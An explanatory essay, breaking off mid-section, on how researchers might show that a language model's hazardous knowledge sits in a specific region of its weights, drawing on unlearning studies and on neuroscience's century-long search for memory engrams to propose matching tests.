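# Evidence That a Model's Hazardous Knowledge Has Been Located

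## What it means to say that knowledge is located in a model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Some of what a model learns in training is hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A localization claim assigns specified knowledge, hazardous or not, to an identified part of the weights, called the region. A developer might report that certain layers hold a model's knowledge of pathogen enhancement, which means altering a microbe so that it spreads more easily or does more damage. A region can be as small as a single weight or as large as several layers.

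If the claim is true, the developer can delete the region and keep the rest of the model. It can then consider publishing the weights, which it cannot undo. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, point out that anyone who has the weights can remove safeguards that sit outside them, so the developer has to deal with the knowledge itself. The developer could also give the complete model to vetted researchers and the reduced one to the public. Jin and colleagues built such pairs by moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts added to three existing models. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved certain weights for a chosen subject from the start of training and set them to zero at the end. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a model with four detachable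 modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, so that different users could receive different combinations.

In all of these projects, the researchers directed the knowledge to a chosen part of the model. Locating knowledge is harder in an ordinary model, where researchers have to search for it after training. A claim to have found it can be wrong in two ways. The region may hold only part of the hazardous knowledge, in which case a developer who deletes it releases a dangerous model believing it is safe. Or the region may hold much other knowledge, in which case deleting it also removes biology that doctors and students need. Even Jin and colleagues, who chose the location themselves, found that some hazardous knowledge remained in the original weights, and they added a separate cleanup step.

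### Weights, activations and layers

A model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. They change with each input, while the model's weights stay the same. Much of the evidence for localization claims comes from observing or altering activations, but the claims, and any deletions based on them, are about weights.

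Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For example, at the end of "The capital of France is", attention can bring in information the model has already computed at the word "France". The MLP, also called the feed-forward layer, then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total that passes from layer to layer, and the model makes its prediction from the final total.

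### The MLP layer as a memory

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, and researchers often propose them as the place where facts live. The standard picture comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out a constant term, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents one position in the text. Each $k_i$ is a "key", a row of weights that the layer compares with $x$; the better the match, the larger the product $x \cdot k_i$. The function $f$ turns negative products into zero, so keys that do not match add nothing to the output. Each matching key adds its "value", $v_i$, in proportion to the strength of the match. A key and its value together make up one neuron. In the simplest interpretation, one key would respond to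 "the capital of France", its value would raise the probability of "Paris", and deleting the fact would mean erasing that pair.

Geva and colleagues studied the keys and values in a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to time ranges such as opening hours, and one in layer 16 to television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a value promoted most matched the next word of its key's top fragment at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower layers, the two almost never matched.

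Most of these patterns do not resemble facts. A typical input also activates hundreds of key-value pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair. The key-value description remains in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates the formula and offers knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it. But "key-value memory" never meant that each fact is stored in its own pair.

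### Editing and unlearning

Knowledge editing changes weights so that a model states a different fact, say that the capital of France is Lyon. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. An unlearning method needs a forget set, the examples whose knowledge should go, and a retain set, the examples whose knowledge should survive. As Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, describe, methods usually combine two penalties:

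$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

In RMU, a common method, the forget penalty falls as the model's activations on forget-set text move toward a random direction, and the retain penalty stays low as long as activations on retain-set text match those of the original model. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain penalty relative to the forget penalty, and Atil and colleagues found that its best value varied a lot between models and datasets. The formula doesn't specify where the knowledge is located, so a method can lower both penalties without anyone learning where it was.

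Testing an unlearning method on real knowledge is difficult because nobody knows exactly what the model read about the subject or how often. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by inventing 200 authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of them, 4,000 in all, using assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. In an early batch without assigned attributes, most of the authors had birth years in the 1970s, and the words "tides" and "shadows" kept recurring in their book titles. The researchers train a model on all 200 authors and then use an unlearning method to remove its knowledge of 2, 10 or 20 of them. The other invented authors form the retain set, and questions about real authors and world facts test whether the damage has spread further.

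Since the authors are fictitious, the model can have learned about them only from this extra training. It can therefore be compared with a second model trained on everything except the forget set, a comparison that isn't available for real knowledge. Good unlearning should make the first model behave like the second. To compare them, Maini and colleagues use a "truth ratio", the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct one. This can reveal when a model no longer recites the correct answer but still gives it a higher probability than the wrong ones. None of the four methods they tried unlearned effectively.

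TOFU has since become a standard test, alongside WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. TOFU's results may not apply to hazardous knowledge, because a model could store a biography it learned in a short round of extra training quite differently from virology it learned from thousands of papers.

### Three meanings of "located"

Someone who reports having located the fact that Paris is the capital of France could mean any of the following.

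- Representational: it is possible to read the fact from the region. Researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, on the region's activations and check whether it can predict the capital.
- Causal: interfering with the region changes what the model says about the capital. A common way to interfere is ablation, which means disabling the region to see what is lost.
- Editable: changing the region's weights changes the fact, so that the model says Lyon and its other facts survive.

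One of these can hold without the others. Suppose that certain keys in an MLP layer respond whenever the running total contains "Paris", but that their values are close to zero. A probe on those activations would reliably identify the capital, even though the model does not use the fact there. Switching the keys off or rewriting them would have almost no effect, because they add almost nothing to the output.

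Suppose a neuron in an early layer recognizes France under any name and passes on the signal "this is France". The model cannot name the capital of France without this neuron, so the neuron is causal. But it contains nothing about Paris, and a probe that output "Paris" from its signal would have learned the capital from the probe's own training examples. An editor also could not use the neuron to change the model's answer to Lyon without disturbing everything else the model says about France.

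Neurons rather like this seem to exist. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that respond consistently to one person or place, which they call entity cells. When they multiplied the activation of the Obama cell by minus three, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of 200 popular entities, 131 had a cell that passed this kind of test. The researchers also replaced the name in a question with a placeholder and switched on the right entity's cell. The correct answer then appeared among the model's top five predictions in 63.3% of cases, against 1.8% with another entity's cell. They describe the cells as access points to knowledge, which is a suitably modest claim. Multiplying by minus three reverses and triples a neuron's activation, which is harsher than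 removing the neuron, and the effects were clearest in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and weaker in the six others.

Spare neurons near the output that never respond to France could satisfy the editable meaning alone. Nobody could read the capital from them, and disabling them would make no difference, but an editor could rewrite them to respond to the question about France's capital and push the output strongly toward "Lyon". Something close to this happens in practice. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and Bansal (2023) changed facts by editing weights away from where causal tracing, a method for finding the activations that matter to an answer, had located them. Some work uses the language of location to mean only editability. In *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), "locating" means selecting layers that are influential and sensitive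 to factual changes. This is a sensible aim for an editing method, but it gives little evidence of where the fact was before the edit.

Even a purely causal claim can depend on how the question is asked. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for small sets of neurons and attention components that support one fact in one format, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a statement to verify. In one model, disabling the set for a given format cut accuracy on facts about countries' official languages by 29% to 89% in that format and by at most 8% in the others. In another model, disabling such sets cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

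The search rewarded sets of weights that did not affect answers in the other formats, so the result shows that such sets exist, and other weights may contribute to the same fact. The result is still a problem for anyone who tests a region with only one kind of question, because a developer could delete the weights behind a model's multiple-choice answers about a pathogen and leave its answers to open questions mostly intact.

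### Storage and retrieval

A model can store a fact but fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that may correctly name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played its first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band first played there. When given a list of options, models answered such reversed questions about as well as direct ones, or better, so they had stored the connection but did not recall it when the question was open-ended.

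To measure the gap, Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the preceding passage, and as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% directly, and 11% to 12% even when they could reason first. The storage test measures only behavior, so a correct completion is good evidence that the fact is somewhere in the weights, but a wrong one could mean that nobody found the right prompt.

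Ablation alone cannot show whether a region stores a fact or only helps retrieve it. If disabling a region stops the model from naming the capital of France, the region may have held the fact, or it may have held a step in retrieving it, as the entity cells appear to do. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, criticize the idea that a fact sits in a few "knowledge neurons", partly because it ignores the role of attention in expressing the fact. If only a retrieval step is deleted, the fact remains in the weights, and a different question or further training may recover it.

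Developers can also deliberately separate storage from expression. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer hazardous questions only when a special marker opens the model's turn, and otherwise to refuse. The serving software controls the marker, and a user who pastes it into a prompt gets a refusal. Without the marker, such a model could look in ordinary use much like one that had lost the knowledge, although by design it retains all of it.

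### Single facts and whole procedures

Hazardous knowledge is rarely a single fact, like the capital of France, that can be stated in one sentence and tested with a few questions. Someone trying to enhance a pathogen would need to know which changes to make, in what order and with what materials, and what to do when a step fails. Most of this is ordinary virology. Roland and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons, and Jin and colleagues assume that the same weights support both legitimate competence and dangerous capability.

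Whoever sorts the texts therefore decides what counts as the knowledge to be located. Shilov and colleagues used an automatic classifier to decide which Wikipedia articles counted as biology, so the weights they set aside were for everything the classifier labeled biology, including harmless botany. A model can also lose only part of its knowledge of a field, so Roland and colleagues score a model by how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to predict text in the field equally well. A score of 0.5 means the model does as well as an ordinary one did halfway through its training. Studies of single facts offer limited guidance about whole fields. Elhelo and colleagues tested only facts that link a subject to an object, such as a company and its headquarters, and Yona and colleagues tested popular people and places.

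Ablation results are also easier to misread when the knowledge is a procedure, because a long protocol can fail if one step is missing. If a region holds a single essential detail and the other nine-tenths of the protocol is spread across the rest of the model, disabling that region would leave the model unable to guide anyone from start to finish. The region would then appear to hold the whole procedure, even though someone who found the missing detail in a textbook could still get the rest from the model.

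## How neuroscientists judge whether they have found a memory trace

Neuroscientists have searched for stored memories in brains for more than a century. They have had to work out what would count as finding one, partly because some of their best-known results were misleading.

### Semon and Lashley

The zoologist Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" in 1904 for the lasting physical change that stores a particular memory. *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) quotes his description of engrams as "enduring though primarily latent modifications". "Latent" means that the change remains in the brain while the animal is not remembering anything. Semon used "ecphory" for the process in which a cue, such as a familiar smell, activates an engram and produces a memory. He declined to guess what the physical change consisted of, and thought it hopeless to look for it with the knowledge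 of his time.

The psychologist Karl Lashley searched for the engram, the physical trace of a memory, in rats. He trained them to run through a maze for a reward, then removed pieces of their cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and tested whether they still knew the route. The more cortex he removed, the worse the rats did, but it made no difference which part he took. After more than 30 years he had not found a site for the memory, and he called the engram "elusive". Most researchers stopped trying to locate one.

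Lashley's failure to find a memory trace did not show that none existed. Josselyn and Tonegawa suggest that he may have used the wrong task, because a rat can solve a well-practiced maze in several ways and could switch to another if it lost one. He may also have cut in the wrong place, since spatial memory depends heavily on the hippocampus, which lies beneath the cortex.

Another explanation comes from Lashley's student Donald Hebb, who proposed that a memory consists of a group of neurons that were active together during an experience and strengthened their connections as a result. Activating some of the group would activate the rest, and losing some would weaken the memory without abolishing it. If the group were scattered widely over the cortex, a cut anywhere would destroy some of its neurons, and the damage to the memory would depend on how much tissue was lost, as Lashley observed.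 His experiments are good evidence against the maze memory being stored in one block of cortex, but he had no way to pick out scattered cells.

### Two sets of criteria

Neuroscientists now draw four defining criteria from Semon's work, which AI researchers have since borrowed. Suppose that a mouse receives an electric shock in a particular box. A change in its brain is an engram of that event if it meets all four:

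- Persistence: the experience caused the change, and the change lasts.
- Ecphory: a cue, such as being back in the box, can awaken the engram so that the mouse behaves as if it remembers.
- Content: the change reflects what happened and predicts what the mouse can later recall. An engram of this box should not make the mouse afraid of every box.
- Dormancy: the change exists between learning and recall, when the mouse is doing neither.

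These criteria define an engram but do not specify experiments. In 2000, Martin, Grimwood and Morris proposed a more practical list. They were asking whether brains store memories by changing the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* summarizes the evidence they wanted to see:

- Detectability: learning produces measurable changes in the strength of synapses.
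- Anterograde alteration: preventing those changes prevents learning.
- Retrograde alteration: interfering with the changes after learning alters or erases the memory.
- Mimicry: making the same changes in an animal that never had the experience gives it the memory.

Correlational evidence can establish detectability and much of persistence, because a researcher can measure a change, wait and measure it again. It can also support content, if different boxes activate different cells and each box reactivates its own cells when the animal returns to it. Dormancy is harder to observe because many methods detect only active neurons. Researchers have to look for structural changes, or mark the neurons during learning and examine them later.

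Testing the remaining criteria requires intervention. Putting a mouse in a box may reactivate certain neurons and also make the mouse freeze in fear without those neurons contributing to the freezing, so testing for ecphory requires switching the neurons on or off. Both kinds of alteration, and mimicry, are interventions by definition.

If a drug given before training prevents a mouse from learning, it may have disturbed the mouse's attention, its perception of the box, the process that forms memories or the place where they would have been stored. Interfering after training rules out most of these explanations. Yet according to *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, by far the most evidence that synaptic changes store memories came from blocking those changes before training, and there was very little evidence that mimicry was possible.

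### Killing and reactivating the cells of a memory

The experiments that revived the search rely on genes that switch on when a neuron has recently been active. Researchers can engineer mice in which this also makes the neuron produce a lasting label. In the first study of this kind, Mark Mayford's laboratory labeled neurons that were active during fear conditioning, in which a mouse hears a tone and receives a shock. Three days later, the researchers put the mice back in the conditioning box. In part of the amygdala, a structure involved in fear, more neurons were active both times than expected by chance. Later studies found that cues from the training reactivated labeled neurons and unrelated cues did not. This gives some support to the content criterion. But most of these studies recorded only which neurons were active, not whether learning had changed their synapses, so they do not meet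 the detectability criterion. They also do not show that the neurons contribute to the memory.

In 2009, Josselyn's laboratory tested whether a fear memory in mice depends on particular neurons by killing those neurons. As she and Tonegawa describe, the researchers used a virus to raise the level of a protein called CREB in a small, random group of neurons in the amygdala. The extra CREB made these neurons more excitable, so they were more likely to become part of whatever memory formed next. The virus also allowed the researchers to kill the same neurons later. When they did this after the mice had learned to fear a tone, the mice froze much less when they heard it.

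Two controls make this result convincing. Killing a similar number of other neurons in the same area had no effect so, unlike in Lashley's rats, the memory loss didn't depend on how much tissue died. The mice could also learn a new fear afterward, so the amygdala still worked. The experiment shows that the mice needed these neurons to express the memory, but not that the neurons stored it. Killing cells that only passed a signal from the ear to a memory stored elsewhere could have had the same effect.

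Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, tried the reverse by switching neurons on. They worked in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2% to 4% of the main cells are active in any given place. Their mice carried genes that made active neurons there produce a light-sensitive protein, but only when the drug doxycycline was absent from their food, so the researchers could choose when to label neurons. They first shone light into the dentate gyrus while the mice were in box A, and the mice hardly froze. They then withdrew the drug for two days and shocked the mice in box B, which labeled the neurons active at the time. After the researchers restored the drug and returned the mice to box A, where they had never been shocked, the mice froze when the light came on.

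The effect was modest at first. Mice froze about 15% of the time under the light, compared with about 60% typically reported for mice put back in the box where they received the shock. Freezing rose to about 25% when the researchers labeled neurons for one day instead of two, which reduced the number of irrelevant cells labeled, and to about 35% when they stimulated both sides of the brain.

Liu and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. Light had no such effect on mice that had gone through the same procedure without a shock, or on mice whose neurons carried a label that did not respond to light. In another group, the researchers labeled neurons while the mice explored a third box, C, and gave the shocks in box B after the labeling had stopped. Shining light on the box C neurons did not make these mice freeze, although they had a fear memory of box B. The effect therefore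 depended on which neurons were labeled, as the content criterion requires.

Liu and colleagues cautioned that neurons can be sufficient for recall without being necessary for it. Signals can reach later parts of the hippocampus by a route that bypasses the dentate gyrus, and the same laboratory had bred mice that formed and recalled fear memories without one of the dentate gyrus's main outputs. According to a 2026 review, *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Denny and colleagues later tested necessity directly and found that switching off labeled dentate gyrus neurons during recall reduced fear.

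Neurons that are both necessary and sufficient may still not be where the memory is stored. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* points out that the light may have worked by activating neurons in the amygdala, which could hold the link between the box and the shock. Lisman (2017), in *Criteria for identifying the molecular basis of the engram (CaMKII, PKMzeta)*, likewise concludes from the experiment that the stimulated cells either contain the engram or excite cells that do.

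### Creating a false memory

In 2013, Steve Ramirez and colleagues used labeled neurons to create a false memory in mice. They labeled the neurons in the dentate gyrus that were active while the mice explored box A. The next day they shocked the mice in box B while using light to reactivate those neurons. Afterward the mice froze in box A, where they had never been shocked, but not in a third box. Mice that were shocked without the light did not develop this fear of box A. Science in the Classroom's *Implanting false memories* reproduces the paper with annotations.

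This result is stronger evidence about the memory's content than Liu and colleagues had. The neurons labeled in their experiment might have carried little more than a general fear signal. Here the researchers labeled neurons before the mice had anything to fear, and the mice later feared box A but not another box. The neurons must therefore have carried, or at least given access to, information that distinguished box A. The false memory also competed with the real one, as two ordinary cues do when an animal learns about both at once. The mice froze less in box B than mice that had received the same shocks without the light.

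When Ramirez and colleagues tried the same procedure in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, it failed. This may be because the groups of neurons for two boxes overlapped by about 30% there, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus, so the light could not activate the neurons for one box without also activating some of those for the other. The light may also have pulsed at the wrong rate. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* reports that neurons in CA1 respond better to 4 pulses of light per second than to the 20 that work in the dentate gyrus. Failing to awaken a memory by stimulating one region is therefore weak evidence that the region plays no part in it.

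False memories of this kind only partly meet the mimicry criterion, since the mice had really visited box A and really received shocks. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe an experiment that used neither a real cue nor a real shock. Researchers stimulated the part of each mouse's brain that responds to a particular odor while also stimulating pathways for either reward or aversion. When the mice later met the real odor, they approached or avoided it accordingly. Josselyn and Tonegawa consider the mimicry criterion met, but Martin and colleagues described mimicry as making the same synaptic changes that learning would have made. In the odor experiment, the researchers supplied an artificial experience and left the mouse's brain to make the changes, so they did not need to know what the changes were or where they occurred.

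None of these experiments shows that a whole memory is in the region the researchers manipulated, because manipulating one region can work even when much of the memory is elsewhere. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe a preliminary study that mapped candidate engram cells for one fear memory across 409 regions of the mouse brain and found that many groups of these cells were connected and became active together. They suggest that the hippocampus may represent the place, the amygdala the unpleasantness, and the cortex the sights and sounds. This would explain why researchers can disrupt or reactivate the same memory by manipulating any of several regions.

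### Silent engrams

A memory can survive even when an animal no longer responds to reminders of the event, as researchers in Tonegawa's laboratory found in 2015. They gave mice shocks in a box and immediately afterward injected anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. Neuroscientists had known for decades that this causes amnesia, and had usually taken it to mean that the memory never became permanent. As expected, the mice froze very little when they returned to the box the next day. But the researchers had also labeled the neurons in the dentate gyrus that were active during training, and when they stimulated these neurons with light, the mice froze. Stimulation still made the mice freeze eight days after training.

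Josselyn and Tonegawa call an engram "silent" when direct stimulation can activate it but natural cues cannot. The synapses seem to explain why. Neurons in an engram normally develop stronger synapses and more spines, the small outgrowths on which they receive signals from other neurons. In the mice given anisomycin, the neurons had not developed these as usual, so ordinary sensory input may have been too weak to activate them.

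Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017), in *Silent memory engrams*, tested this explanation by using a gene to restore the spines. The box could then bring back the memory without the light. This rules out the idea that the light had merely produced an artificial fear response unrelated to the lost memory.

Silent engrams also occur without anisomycin. Josselyn and Tonegawa report that in mice bred to model early Alzheimer's disease, shining light on labeled neurons brought back fear memories the animals could not otherwise recall, and that strengthening the synapses allowed natural cues to work again. Young mice forget early experiences much as human infants do. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers labeled neurons while 17-day-old mice received shocks. The mice froze as adults when the researchers stimulated those neurons at 63 days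 old. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Guskjolen and colleagues also recovered forgotten infant memories by stimulating the dentate gyrus.

If the memory survives when its synapses fail to strengthen, something else must be storing it. *What is memory?* proposes that the memory is stored in the pattern of which neurons connect to which, and that the strength of the synapses determines whether the animal can retrieve it. As evidence, it notes that after anisomycin, labeled neurons in the dentate gyrus still connected preferentially to labeled neurons in the next part of the hippocampus. This proposal is plausible, but it is an inference from what remained, and nobody in these experiments removed only the connections. Freezing is also a crude measure. It shows that the mouse is afraid and, with the right controls, that it fears a particular box, but it shows little about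 how much detail has survived.

### The PKMzeta dispute

The drug anisomycin made a memory seem lost when it was not. In work on an enzyme called PKMzeta, researchers did seem able to erase memories, but they may have been wrong for years about how they did it.

The enzyme PKMzeta appeared to solve the old puzzle of how a synapse stays strong while its proteins are replaced. When a synapse is strongly activated, it can remain stronger for hours or longer, a process called long-term potentiation (LTP) that many neuroscientists consider the basis of memory. But as Lisman notes, the proteins at a synapse break down and are replaced within about a week, while memories can last for years. PKMzeta was a good candidate for maintaining the synapse's strength because, unlike most enzymes in its family, it has no built-in off switch, and neurons keep making it long after LTP begins.

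To test the idea, researchers used ZIP, a small protein fragment designed to block PKMzeta. They trained rats on a slowly rotating platform to avoid a zone where they received shocks, and injected ZIP into the hippocampus one day later. *Enhance, delete, incept* reports that this permanently deleted the rats' memory of the zone. Injecting ZIP into the insula, a region of the cortex involved in taste, also deleted a learned dislike of a taste. Increasing the amount of PKMzeta there strengthened such memories.

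This evidence was stronger than the evidence for most proposed memory traces. The researchers injected ZIP after the animals had learned, so the drug could not have prevented the learning, and the memory was still missing long after the injection. The weak point was the assumption that ZIP worked by blocking PKMzeta.

In 2013, two groups tested that assumption by studying mice without the gene for PKMzeta. *aPKC in neuronal differentiation, maturation and function* reports that the mice learned and remembered normally, and that ZIP still erased their memories even though the enzyme it was supposed to block was absent. ZIP must have erased memories in some other way, at least in these mice. Other studies suggested how it might have done so. One found that ZIP suppressed neurons' activity about as strongly as lidocaine, a local anesthetic. In another, ZIP overexcited cultured neurons and could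 kill them, and so did a scrambled version of ZIP that researchers had been using as a harmless control.

Defenders of PKMzeta replied that mice born without the enzyme might use a substitute. *Compensation for PKMζ in long-term potentiation and spatial long-term memory* (2016) identified a likely one, a closely related enzyme called PKCι/λ, and tested the idea with two blockers. A molecule that stops cells from making PKMzeta disrupted long-term memory in normal mice but not in mice without the PKMzeta gene. A drug that blocks PKCι/λ disrupted memory in the mice without the gene but not in normal mice. This is a much better test than ZIP alone, because a blocker that worked by generally damaging neurons should have affected both kinds of mice.

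The remaining objection came from one of the 2013 studies, in which the researchers had also deleted the gene in adult mice. These mice had grown up with PKMzeta and so had less time to develop a substitute, but their LTP was normal too. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial*, found that adults can compensate quickly. Four weeks after they deleted the gene in adult mice, PKMzeta in the hippocampus had fallen to about 25% of normal, and PKCι/λ had risen to about 400% of normal.

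Tsokas and colleagues then removed both enzymes. In slices of hippocampus from these mice, LTP began but faded after one or two hours, while in slices that still had PKCι/λ it lasted throughout the three-hour recording. In their first session, living mice without either enzyme learned to avoid a shock zone as well as the comparison mice did. But when tested the day after their final training session, they showed no sign of remembering where the zone was.

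This makes the compensation reply much more credible than it was at first. It could also explain why ZIP affects mice without PKMzeta, since ZIP blocks PKCι/λ too. But it does not resolve the doubts about the original experiments, because ZIP still has other effects on neurons. The new results also come from the laboratory that originally proposed PKMzeta as the storage molecule, and the behavioral test compared only two groups of eight mice.

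### Lisman's tests

Lisman's 2017 paper sets out three tests a molecule should pass before anyone says it stores memories. He was looking for a molecule that maintains long-term potentiation (LTP), not one that starts it or one that turns the stored change into a stronger signal.

Lisman's necessity test is to remove the molecule and see whether LTP or memory suffers. If neither does, the molecule is not needed. If memory suffers, the molecule might be involved in forming, keeping or expressing it, so in his view the test can rule a candidate out but cannot show that it stores anything. The PKMzeta mice suggest that even ruling a candidate out is risky when another molecule can take over.

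The occlusion test relies on synapses having a maximum strength. Researchers add an active form of the molecule until the synapses strengthen, and then try to induce LTP. If the molecule works through the same process as LTP, the synapses should strengthen little further. PKMzeta passed this test in slices of brain tissue, where it blocked further LTP, but in living animals, extra PKMzeta led to more LTP and better memory.

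Lisman considered only the erasure test strong enough to identify a storage molecule. After an animal has learned something, researchers attack the molecule with an agent, remove the agent, and then test the animal. If the memory comes back, the agent had only blocked its expression. If it does not, they train the animal again, because an animal with a damaged hippocampus would also perform badly. On this view, the memory was erased if the animal has lost it but can relearn it. ZIP had seemed to erase memories by this test, but the test means little if the agent attacks more than its intended target.

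Lisman's own candidate was another enzyme, CaMKII. In an experiment he helped run, rats learned to avoid a shock zone, and several days later researchers injected a virus that made their neurons briefly produce a defective form of CaMKII. More than a week after the injection, when production had stopped, the rats had largely lost the memory, but they could relearn to avoid the zone. A virus carrying the normal form, which differs by a single amino acid, did not erase the memory. Lisman concluded that memory storage depends on CaMKII.

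Other researchers disagreed. Sacktor and Fenton (2018), in *What does LTP tell us about the roles of CaMKII and PKMζ*, applied Lisman's three tests and favored PKMzeta, whose inhibition reverses LTP that is already established. *In memoriam*, a set of commentaries published after Lisman's death, includes the complaint that he chose his evidence selectively. He had compared mice that lacked PKMzeta entirely with mice that had an altered form of CaMKII. A fairer comparison would have used mice that lack the main form of CaMKII entirely, and these mice keep substantial LTP. Tsokas and colleagues, including Sacktor and Fenton, maintain that CaMKII starts LTP but does not sustain it.

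By Lisman's standards, though, their own 2026 experiment is a test of necessity. They deleted the second gene three weeks before training the mice, so the missing enzymes could have been needed to form a long-term memory, to keep it, or both. LTP began normally and then faded, but this doesn't show which of these explains the result. Lisman had warned that the later phase of LTP has its own starting process, which the loss of a molecule could disrupt even if that molecule never stored anything.

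Silent engrams also complicate the erasure test. In the CaMKII experiment, the researchers judged that the memory was gone because the rats no longer avoided the shock zone when returned to the platform. The mice treated with anisomycin also failed their memory test when returned to their box, yet their memory was still recoverable. To learn whether interfering with CaMKII destroyed the rats' memory or only silenced it, researchers would have to label the neurons during training and then try to reactivate the memory directly.

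## Turning the engram criteria into tests on model weights

Each of the neuroscientists' criteria has a counterpart that researchers can test on a model. Meeting all of them takes more evidence than is usual in work on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, describes localization as finding the components where a piece of knowledge is easiest to decode or has the most causal influence. It calls this a useful starting point, but not sufficient on its own.

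The table below lists a test for each criterion, using the example of a developer who claims that a certain region holds a model's knowledge of smallpox. A transplant copies a region's learned weights into a model that lacks the knowledge. A matched random region is a control, chosen at random from regions of the same size and type as the claimed one.

| Criterion | Test | What the region could still be if it passes |
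|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Disable the region and check that the model loses its knowledge of smallpox but keeps its knowledge of measles | A retrieval step that the model uses only for smallpox |
| Reactivation | Ask about smallpox in many ways and check that the region responds each time, and does not respond to other diseases | A region that responds to smallpox but has no effect on the answers |
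| Necessity | Ablation: disable the region, then a matched random region, and compare the losses | A retrieval step, or one part of the knowledge |
| Sufficiency | Transplant: copy the region into a model that knows nothing about smallpox, and question that model | A switch that releases knowledge the second model already had |
| Persistence and dormancy | Check that the region's weights changed when the model learned about smallpox, and that the knowledge survives later training on other subjects | One of many regions that changed at the same time |

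Ablation and transplant tests work best together. A region that only recognizes the word "smallpox" and signals the weights that hold the facts would pass the ablation test. But copying that region into a model trained without any text about smallpox would not give that model the facts.

A model in use trivially meets the persistence and dormancy criteria, because its weights do not change. The criteria are informative only during training. If a region's weights were the same before and after the model was trained on text about smallpox, the model did not use that region to store what it learned from the text.

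### How models differ from brains

In some ways models are much easier to study than brains. Researchers can read every weight, copy the model as often as they like, and undo any change exactly. Lashley could remove a given piece of a rat's cortex only once, and his next rat had learned the maze in its own way. A researcher can disable a thousand regions of the same model, restoring the original weights each time, so testing matched random regions takes only computing time. Mimicry, which neuroscientists find hard to demonstrate, can be done by copying weights from one file to another.

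Copying works only between closely related models, though. Two models that start from different random weights use the same position in the same layer for unrelated purposes, so a region from one would be meaningless in the other. Researchers usually avoid this problem by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a particular task or set of facts. Hazardous knowledge learned during a model's main training is harder to test, because the developer rarely has a second copy that lacks only that knowledge.

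The most serious difference is that nothing labels a weight when a model learns a fact. *Neuronal Ensembles Organize Activity to Generate Contextual Memory* describes how neuroscientists can use genes such as c-Fos and Arc to tag the neurons active during learning. They tag the cells before testing the animal's memory, so the test can show that they tagged the wrong ones.

In ordinary training, each step slightly changes nearly every weight in response to a batch of texts on many subjects. A developer can save copies of the model along the way and subtract one from the next, but the difference mixes together everything the model learned in between. So researchers usually select weights by their effect on the model's answers, then test them for that same effect. A region chosen this way is likely to pass, at least on similar questions. One remedy is to run the same search on a model that never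 learned the subject, which shows how good a region the search can produce when the model lacks the knowledge.

### Grafting a skill

*In Search of the Engram in LLMs*, a 2025 blog post by Kim and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICLR, was an early attempt to apply the idea of an engram to language models. It reports no new experiments, but reinterprets two existing methods, ROME and grafting, as searches for engrams. ROME is a knowledge-editing method, and grafting moves a learned skill from one model to another.

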